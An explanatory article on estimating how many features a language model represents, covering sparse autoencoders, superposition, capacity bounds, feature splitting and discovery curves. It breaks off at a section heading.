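# Estimating how many features a neural network represents from feature discovery curves

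## Features, sparse autoencoders and the count of what has not been found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Ideally each part stands for one thing that the larger network represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. Researchers choose the number of parts before training. In an SAE with a million parts, many are interpretable. Larger SAEs contain new ones that have no counterpart in the smaller SAE, and nobody knows how large an SAE would have to be before new ones stopped appearing.

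The best-known case is Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on it, the smallest with about 1 million parts and the largest with about 34 million. Even in the largest, they could find parts for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Sonnet could list them all when asked. They had no estimate of how many features the model contained, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", but gave no method for arriving at the figure.

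Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have only the ones they caught, and they have developed statistics for estimating the rest. Whether those statistics can also estimate the number of features in a network, or at least bound it, depends a good deal on what a feature is and how an SAE produces its list of features.

### Features as directions

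A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction in that space. Under this assumption, the more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation extends in its direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add up.

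Counting features would be easy if each had a direction at right angles to all the others, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this in tiny networks given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

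This packing causes interference because the directions overlap, so one active feature also registers as slight activity in its neighbours. The interference matters little for rare features, since they seldom occur together. Language models probably have a great many rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that the models have information about modestly famous people, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

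Under superposition, a layer's width no longer indicates how many features it represents. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and geometry alone does not determine how many of them a network uses. Elhage and colleagues noted that anyone trying to recover these directions after training must also work out how many to look for.

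### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE consists of units called latents. Each latent i has a set of encoder weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a direction dᵢ. The encoder turns an activation x into one strength per latent, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation and b a constant offset. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

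‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent, which pushes most latents to zero on any token, hence "sparse". Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

A small example adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and the network stores three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that an SAE has three latents with these directions, uses the same vectors as encoder weights, and has no biases.

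| Features present | Activation | Latent strengths | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| First and second, each at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| All three, each at strength 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

In the first row, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The encoder sets the negative ones to zero, and the result is exact. In the second row, the right latents activate, but at half their proper strength. In the third, the features cancel out, so no decoder could distinguish this activation from one with no features present. So three features fit into two dimensions as long as they mostly occur one at a time.

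The example is easier than practice because the SAE starts from the right directions. Nobody knows a real network's features beforehand, and the SAE's directions are whatever training produces. In the Sonnet experiments, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, may contain an unknown number of features.

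### Latents are not features

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a latent, which is a component of the SAE (an encoder and decoder pair produced by training), from a feature, which is a property of the network under study that a latent may or may not capture. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size. A good deal of published writing treats this number as the number of features in the network, partly because many papers use "feature" for both latents and features. Shi and colleagues note that the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, came with a warning that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

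Latents may not correspond one-to-one with features. A narrow dictionary can merge several correlated features into one latent, and a wide one can give several latents to a single feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) bases its model of SAE training on the second possibility. In the model, feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, which leave an error Lᵢ(nᵢ). Training then amounts to choosing the nᵢ to minimise Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with the nᵢ adding up to the dictionary size. Some features may get no latent. If a common feature has a complicated shape, extra latents may reduce the error more by covering it in finer detail than by capturing a rare feature for the first time. The model assumes that features do not overlap, which is false in practice, as the paper notes, but the possibility of missing rare features does not seem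 to depend on this assumption.

Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million live latents out of 34 million. Amodei credits the work with finding "over 30 million features", which matches the size of that dictionary rather than its number of live latents. The number of dead latents also depends on the sample size. A latent that fires at random on one token in 10 million has more than a one-in-three chance of never firing in the sample, so some of the latents counted as dead may just be rare.

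A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires, and it varies enormously between latents. Some fire on a large share of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that these latents often reflect something real, although many researchers had suspected that they were artefacts of training. When they removed the part of the activations that these latents covered and trained a new SAE on the rest, few such latents formed.

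Most latents fire rarely. The firing frequencies of all latents must add up to the average number active per token, which was below 300 for Sonnet. The average live latent therefore fired less than once in about 3,400 tokens in the smallest dictionary and less than once in about 39,000 in the largest, so the extra latents in a larger dictionary are generally rare.

### Why anyone wants the total

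Researchers are interested in a complete count because they hope it would help show that a model is safe. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a powerful tool for showing that a model will not do certain things. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah gave "a model will never lie" as an example of such a claim. Testing cannot establish this, because however many prompts testers try, the model may behave differently on the next one. A complete set of features would give them a finite list to check instead. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

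Finding a latent that responds to deception is some evidence that the network represents deception, but finding none in a list of unknown coverage is very little evidence that it doesn't. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are all different, so even with a complete list, researchers would still have to work out when each feature is active and what the network does with it.

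An estimate of the total also has a more practical use. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of Sonnet's features with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. Before training a dictionary ten times larger, an estimate could help researchers judge whether it would find most of the missing features or hardly any.

Such estimates assume that a network has a definite list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that hoping to enumerate features seems to presuppose a single, objective way of dividing a network into them, and they doubt that SAEs find one. Shi and colleagues reviewed the field's open problems in 2026 and concluded that the question "how many features does a model have?" needs reformulating before anyone can answer it.

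### The analogy with unseen species

Suppose two teams survey insects in different forests, and each records 100 species. The first team saw almost every species dozens of times, while the second saw 40 of its 100 only once. The second forest almost certainly holds more unrecorded species, because if so many were seen only once, many others must have been missed by chance. Ecologists have formulas based on this reasoning that estimate the number of unseen species from the number of rarely seen ones. The same approach might work for a neural network, with the number of rarely found features indicating how many have not been found.

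Estimating the total this way requires a unit that stays the same as sampling continues, as a species does in an ecological survey. SAE latents can split as the dictionary grows. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary gave way to two latents in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with nothing resembling them in that part of the smallest. The earthquake latents look like new species and the San Francisco ones like a finer classification of an old one, yet both add to the number of latents. If the splitting never stops, the total will depend on how finely one chooses to divide the features.

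It is also unclear what should count as a sample. Latents are far from independent, unlike insects caught in a trap, because an SAE has a fixed number of them and training adjusts them all together, so what one latent covers affects what is left for the others. Tokens or separate training runs could serve as samples instead, but runs that differ only in their random starting weights can disagree widely. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of latents in common in an SAE for Llama 3 8B. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports anything from about 64% stable latents to almost none, depending on how many may be active at once. The training data also limits which features can be counted. The Sonnet SAEs were trained on one layer of the model, using text that contained no images and none of the dialogue format in which people use it, so an estimate based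 on them does not cover features that occur only in such dialogues.

Identification may be the hardest part. Researchers can compare two latents by their directions, by the tokens on which they fire or by their effects on the model's output, and Suvorikova and colleagues stress that these comparisons can give conflicting results. A convincing description of a feature also doesn't prove that the feature is real. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found one in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and in 82% for directions picked at random.

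Matching errors distort the estimate most when they affect rarely seen features, because the formulas rely on those counts. If two latents represent the same feature but fail to match, a feature seen twice is counted as two features seen once, and the estimate of how many are missing goes up. Latents that rarely fire also seem to be the least reliable. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine training runs, the latents that fired least often were the ones that no other run reproduced.

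## Choosing which number to estimate

Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty open questions from earlier work and recorded what had become of each. They split "How many features does a model have?" into four narrower questions: how many features a layer can represent, how many a readout can recover together, how many a network can compute, and how many latents a dictionary has. Most people probably want to know how many features a given network has learned, which is not one of the four.

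The theoretical limits on representing, recovering and computing features all depend on the layer's width. The examples below use a width of 4,096, as in Meta's language model Llama 2 7B. In the formulas, m is the width, F is the total number of features and k is the number active at once.

### How many directions fit

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer depends on how much overlap is tolerated. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) bases this tolerance on a model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Guha took the cosine similarity of every pair and set the tolerance at the mean plus two standard deviations, which is 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. At that tolerance, the standard formula for random vectors gives only about 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 token embeddings. Guha concluded that training packs vectors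 far better than chance does. The comparison is shaky because the formula requires every pair to stay within the tolerance, and a cut-off at two standard deviations leaves some pairs above it.

Guha used an optimizer to push up to 32,000 vectors apart, to see what better packing could achieve, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B, over a thousand times more than the largest set tested. A simpler formula in the same paper fits the data almost as well, but gives about 2.2 billion for the same width and tolerance. Tolerance matters even more than the choice of formula. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by almost a million. Guha describes the result as a bound on "geometric possibility, not realized usage" and recommends it mainly for comparing models.

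Some of the other quantities that researchers call capacity hardly limit the total at all. Shi and colleagues list seven, including these three:

- Feature capacity assigns each feature a share of a dimension, and the shares add up to at most m. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions have 2/5 each. Since the shares can shrink indefinitely, the sum doesn't limit the number of features.
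- The Welch bound says that among F directions of unit length, some pair must overlap by at least √((F − m) / (m(F − 1))). At a width of 4,096 this never exceeds 1/64, however large F is.
- Information-theoretic capacity counts distinguishable activations. If each of 4,096 coordinates can take 256 values, an activation holds 32,768 bits. Specifying which 100 features are active takes roughly 100 log₂(F/100) bits, so F could reach about 10¹⁰⁰ before the bits ran out.

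### How many features one readout can recover

Fitting directions into a space doesn't guarantee that anything can read them when several are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the usual assumption that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Linear access means that each feature also has a probe, a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within an error ε. They require this to work for every combination of up to k active features, with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, the width needed has nearly matching bounds:

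- a width of order k² log F is enough;
- a width of order (k² / log k) · log(F/k) is necessary.

A width of order k² log F / ε² is enough because random directions in that many dimensions overlap by less than ε/k. If each feature's direction is also used as its probe, each active feature changes any other feature's reading by less than ε/k, so k active features change it by less than ε.

The other direction is harder, because the probes may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues show that in a narrower layer, any sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. This implies so many interfering pairs that some feature must have at least 2k others disturbing its probe. At least k of those push the reading in the same direction, and if all k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

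For a fixed number k of active features, the total F can therefore grow exponentially with the width m, but it falls quickly as k rises. A decoder that uses sparse recovery instead of linear access can recover many more features. It searches for the feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the activation. Classical results show that a width of order k log(F/k) is then enough, which is linear in k. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, log F grows like m/k² for linear access and like m/k for sparse recovery. With 100 active features and a width of 4,096, these ratios are 0.4 and 41.

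An ordinary SAE doesn't run such a search. Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, the nearly quadratic requirement remains even when the probes have a bias and a cut-off at zero, as in an SAE's encoder. A network that decodes its own activations over several layers might therefore use features that an SAE cannot read reliably.

The quadratic requirement may be too pessimistic for ordinary text, since it covers every possible combination of active features, including the worst. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for one fixed combination and random feature directions, a width of order k log F is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. The table applies the inequalities from both proofs to a width of 4,096, with an error of at most one half and no noise.

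| Features active at once | Total guaranteed readable in every combination | Total guaranteed readable in a given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 5 | 28,000 | 10⁴² |
| 10 | nothing beyond 4,096 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | nothing beyond 4,096 | 650 million |
| 40 | nothing beyond 4,096 | nothing beyond 4,096 |

A layer can represent 4,096 features in any case by giving them perpendicular directions. The other entries are lower bounds, so the true maximum may be higher. The Sonnet dictionaries had up to 300 latents active per token, and with that many active features, neither proof guarantees more than 4,096 at this width.

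If features only need to be readable by linear probes, the number of nearly perpendicular directions is also not a reliable upper limit on the number of features. Each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, and those directions can be similar to one another. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions almost coincide and linear probes still recover every feature.

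### How many features a network can compute

The limits are much tighter for computing new features than for storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that receives on-or-off features and must output F new ones. Each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only when both inputs are on. The architecture is fixed, and only the network's parameters determine which ANDs it computes and in what order.

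The bound comes from counting parameter settings. A given set of F ANDs has F! possible orders, and each order needs a different setting, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(F!) bits, which is roughly F log₂ F. A network with a constant number of m × m layers and a constant number of bits per parameter holds on the order of m² bits, so F is at most on the order of m² / log m. For a width of 4,096, m² is about 16.8 million and log₂ m is 12, which gives about 1.4 million ANDs, up to an unknown constant factor.

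That constant can be large. Because log₂(F!) must fit into the available bits, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per parameter limits F to about 12 million. At the same precision, the limit for all 7 billion parameters of Llama 2 7B is about 3.7 billion. If concepts behaved like arbitrary ANDs, Amodei's "billion or more concepts" would be too many for the single matrix but not for the whole model.

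They may not, and the bound has other assumptions that matter here:

- It applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every ordering. One trained network computes one function, which may have a much shorter description. Adler and Shavit say that their limit concerns what an architecture can express before training.
- It assumes that the order of the outputs matters. When it doesn't, and the network may err on a small share of inputs, their bound on the number of parameter bits loses its logarithmic factor, and the ceiling rises to order m².
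- It limits what a given set of parameters computes, which can differ from what a layer holds. In a transformer, the activation at one layer also carries features that earlier layers computed.

Two other results show how much capacity depends on the task. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts the near-quadratic capacity with a construction by Hänni and colleagues, which handles circuits of width about m^1.5, or roughly 260,000 when m is 4,096, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit handle wider circuits by rounding the values to zeros and ones after each stage.

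Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, get a far larger number by counting resources differently. They show that a stored vector needs a width of only order k log F for threshold units to read off the ANDs of all pairs of features, so the number of ANDs can be exponential in the width. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because the task is fixed in advance and each AND has its own readout unit, which Li and colleagues leave out of the width. The number also depends on the definition of success. With the best thresholds and k small enough relative to F, the width must be about 4k log F for the expected number of errors to approach zero, but only about 2k log F for all outputs to be correct with high probability. At a fixed width, the second, looser standard roughly squares the number of features allowed.

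### What training keeps

A network may represent fewer features than it has capacity for. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied its width. Although all features were equally frequent and important, in narrow networks they split into a represented group, whose directions had substantial length, and a group whose directions had almost none. As the width grew, more features joined the represented group, until at a critical width the network represented all of them.

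A trade-off in the training loss explains this. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the width. Representing it causes interference, which adds more to the loss when many features are active and less when the layer is wide. Guo and colleagues derive a critical width of order k log(F/k), the same form as the sparse-recovery bound. Below this width, the network learns fewer features than are available, though still more than the layer's width.

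Real features differ greatly in frequency. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the common ones were more likely to be represented, and representing all the features took a wider network. The lengths of the directions also varied with frequency, so features divided less cleanly into present and absent. Although every direction in this toy network is known, Guo and colleagues report an effective number of features, calculated from the lengths, instead of a simple count. If language models behave similarly, their rarest features may be only weakly represented, and any count will need a cut-off.

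### The number to estimate

The ceilings can rule out absurdly large totals. For example, some ordered lists of a billion ANDs can't be computed by any setting of a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per parameter. But for the same width, the ceilings range from about a million to numbers with a hundred digits, depending on the task and the decoder, and a network may have learned far fewer features than any of them allows. Shi and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the packing degree, which is the number of overlapping features that a given type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the width. Calculating it requires already having a list of features, and they found no reported value for any trained network.

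Counting everything a probe can read would include too much. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni's group showed that suitable random single-layer networks make the AND of every pair of input features readable without being trained to compute it. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. A sensible count should therefore include only features that have their own direction in the sum that makes up the activation.

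The most useful target for an unseen-species estimate is the number of features that a network has learned to represent at one layer, on a stated corpus and above a stated firing frequency. Counting at one layer avoids counting a feature again at every layer that passes it on. The corpus must be stated because a feature that is common in computer code may never occur in novels. The frequency floor excludes features too rare for the available data to reveal.

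## How many new features a larger dictionary finds

One way to estimate how many features a network represents is to train increasingly large SAEs on the same layer and count the distinct features each one finds. Plotting the count against dictionary size gives a discovery curve, and if the curve levelled off, its level would be an estimate of the total. But some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary only split features that a smaller one had already found.

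### Three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their three SAEs on Sonnet's middle layer. In preliminary runs, the training loss fell roughly as a power law in computing power. A power law has no natural stopping point, so this trend did not indicate how many latents would be enough.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
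| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, so the slower growth in live latents may be due more to their method than to Sonnet.

To find out which concepts had a latent, they gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the text on which it fired, and a human rater judged whether the explanation identified the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists in general did not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" was just enough. The 60% figure for London's boroughs comes from this test.

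Templeton and colleagues then tested whether frequency explained which concepts were missing. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts are imprecise, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was similar across the four categories, and slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three dictionaries gave nearly the same curve, which rose gradually from rare concepts that seldom had a latent to common ones that nearly always did.

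They extrapolated from this that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. If a feature must also appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the data would have to grow in proportion.

The extrapolation reaches a billion live latents, 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has, while the three dictionaries cover only an 11-fold range. Nobody can set the number of live latents in advance. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only 4.3 times as many live ones. If that trend continued, a dictionary would need about 19 billion latents to have a billion live ones. Checking them would also take more data, because the existing test on 10 million tokens would class about 99% of such rare latents as dead.

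The rule relates a concept's frequency to the dictionary size at which that concept is likely to get a latent. Even if the rule holds, it does not give the total number of features, because the number of concepts at each frequency is unknown. A billion live latents might cover a billion features or far fewer.

The test is also limited as evidence about Sonnet itself for two other reasons. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the rebuilt activations, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. And because the SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's, Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in Sonnet's affects whether it gets a latent. If the frequency in the SAEs' data is what matters, training the SAEs on different text would change which concepts get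 latents even if Sonnet stayed the same.

### Separating new latents from finer versions of old ones

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace a single latent as the dictionary grows, as with the San Francisco latents in Sonnet. Bussmann and Leask report a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. A dictionary of 768 latents had one weekday latent, while a dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for individual days.

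They wanted to know how much of a larger dictionary consists of such finer versions, so they developed a method called stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the smaller SAE lacked the latent's information, and rise if it already had it, because the sum would then include that information twice.

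Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compared each latent's decoder direction in the larger SAE with all the decoder directions in the smaller SAE. If the highest similarity was at most 0.7, they called the latent novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, meaning a copy or a finer version of a latent in the smaller SAE.

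One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on tokens where the "make sure" latent was active than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher, which suggests that the smaller SAE was missing this feature.

Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest, which had 768. Adding each of the 1,536 on its own to the smaller SAE gave these results:

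| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once reduced its error by almost 10%, so the novel group does seem to contain new information. But nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error. If latents were classified by their effect on the error instead of their direction, 909 of them, or 59%, would count as new. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they give an overall figure of about 35% novel for the larger SAEs they compared.

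In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extended the work and applied it to two Gemma Scope SAEs, using a lower threshold of 0.4. They also compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a match at a threshold of 0.7. About 6% would therefore look novel without any increase in size, far less than 43%. This baseline could be much higher for larger dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found little overlap between training runs on Llama 3 8B.

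Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues used them to replace similar latents already there. They linked each latent in the larger SAE to every latent in the smaller one whose similarity to it was above the threshold. Then, in each connected group, they replaced all the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's at once. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents per token. This fits the idea that finer versions of old latents mainly reduce the sparsity penalty, while novel latents mainly reduce the reconstruction error.

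Bussmann and Leask's post also contains something close to a discovery curve. Starting with the 768-latent dictionary, they went through the larger ones in order of size and kept only latents whose similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7. They kept about 40,200 of the 97,536 latents in the seven dictionaries. In the first step, 43% of the added latents passed the filter, and over all six steps about 41% did. The share of latents that seemed new therefore barely fell as the dictionaries grew 64-fold.

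If every latent that passes the filter represents a new feature, even the largest of these dictionaries was far from complete, although GPT-2 Small is a small model. But the filter can also let through latents produced by splitting. Suppose a broad latent splits into n narrower ones that are perpendicular to one another, and the broad latent points along their average. Each narrow latent then has a similarity of 1/√n to the broad one, which is 0.71 for two narrow latents and 0.58 for three, so after a three-way split all three would pass as novel. It is unclear how often real splits look like this. Narrow latents may well have similar directions, which would keep their similarity to the broad latent above the threshold.

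### Latents that combine several features

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no extra information. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the first approach would need 200 latents and the second 10,000.

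To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE instead of on the network's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

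Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving a small OpenAI model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate.

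They conclude that no single dictionary size lets an SAE find a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task.

The evidence that large dictionaries contain many combinations seems good, but it doesn't show that they contain only combinations. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% may be the meta-SAE's error, or it may include something specific to Einstein that no mixture of science and Germany captures. If it is all error, the 49,152 latents represent closer to 2,304 features, but if every latent has its own specific part, the number may be closer to 49,152.

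### Why splitting need not stop

The sparsity penalty in the standard SAE loss also explains why a dictionary can keep splitting. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions of length 1 both fire at strength 1 on some activation. Together they add 2 to the penalized sum. A new latent of length 1 in the direction of the activation can give the same reconstruction while adding only √2, or about 1.41. Dorrell (2026) uses this argument in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* to show that, with enough latents, an optimal solution gives every data point its own latent.

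Fewer latents may achieve the same loss, because activations on the same ray from the SAE's constant offset can share a latent and those very close to the offset need none. Dorrell also shows that another latent cannot reduce the loss once no activation has a reconstruction error above λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. The dictionary size at which a discovery curve goes flat may therefore depend on the data and on λ, which the researcher chooses, as much as on the number of features in the network.

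The same theory explains why broad latents tend to disappear when narrower ones appear. Suppose a network represents both "dog" and "labrador", and "labrador" is present only when "dog" is. Dorrell proves that a dictionary with one latent for each cannot be at a minimum of the loss unless their directions coincide. Latents that never fire together, such as one for labradors and one for other dogs, are stable. When the broad latent fails to fire on labradors, this is a case of absorption, which also complicates matching. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found none that violated the condition.

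These results are for an idealised SAE that has the standard penalty and finds the best strengths for every activation, so they may not apply to designs that fix the number of active latents. They show that splitting can continue until there is one latent per data point, but dictionaries in use have many fewer latents than training tokens. The results don't show how much of a dictionary of 34 million latents consists of splits.

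### A model of how training allocates latents

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives a way to calculate how latents divide between new features and old ones. In its model, training divides N latents among the features to minimise the total error Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the error on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. Suppose the features are ranked from most to least frequent and pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α), so that a larger α makes frequency fall faster with rank.

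The simplest features are discrete, meaning either absent or present at a fixed strength. The loss on such a feature is 1 with no latent and λ with one, and a second latent doesn't lower it further. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best use of N latents is one for each of the N most common features, and the number of features found, D, equals N. The loss from the missing features is proportional to the sum of their frequencies, which falls as N^−α, so even this simple case reproduces the power laws that researchers observe.

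Feature manifolds change the result. A feature manifold is a feature whose values fill a curve or surface instead of a single direction, as the days of the week do if a network arranges them in a circle. An SAE can cover such a shape with many latents, each responsible for a small stretch. Suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as n^−β when it has n latents. The best allocation then follows in three steps:

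1. At the optimum, one more latent must save the same amount on every feature, or moving a latent from one feature to another would reduce the loss. The saving is β pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β), so nᵢ must be proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)), and hence to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).
2. The last feature found is the one whose share has shrunk to about one latent. If its rank is D, then nᵢ = (D/i)^γ.
3. The shares add up to N, so N = D^γ (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ).

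If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1, and the sum in brackets grows roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). This makes D about (1 − γ)N, so the SAE finds features in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant however large D becomes. N is then proportional to D^γ, which gives

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about 5.4 times as many features. The next table compares this with the other cases, using the formula in step 3.

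| Latents | Found if all are discrete | Found if α = 0.1, β = 0.5 | Found if α = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 275,000 | 10,600 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 2.7 million | 57,000 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 27 million | 305,000 |

In the last column, the most common feature takes about 30% of all latents. The absolute numbers are rough because they depend on using one latent as the cut-off and on assuming that every feature has the same loss curve.

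A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a separate simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. With β well below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. At this α, the feature at rank 3 million is about 5 billion times rarer than the most common one, so even a tiny improvement on the common feature lowers the SAE's loss more than a first latent for the rare one would.

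### Which case real dictionaries are in

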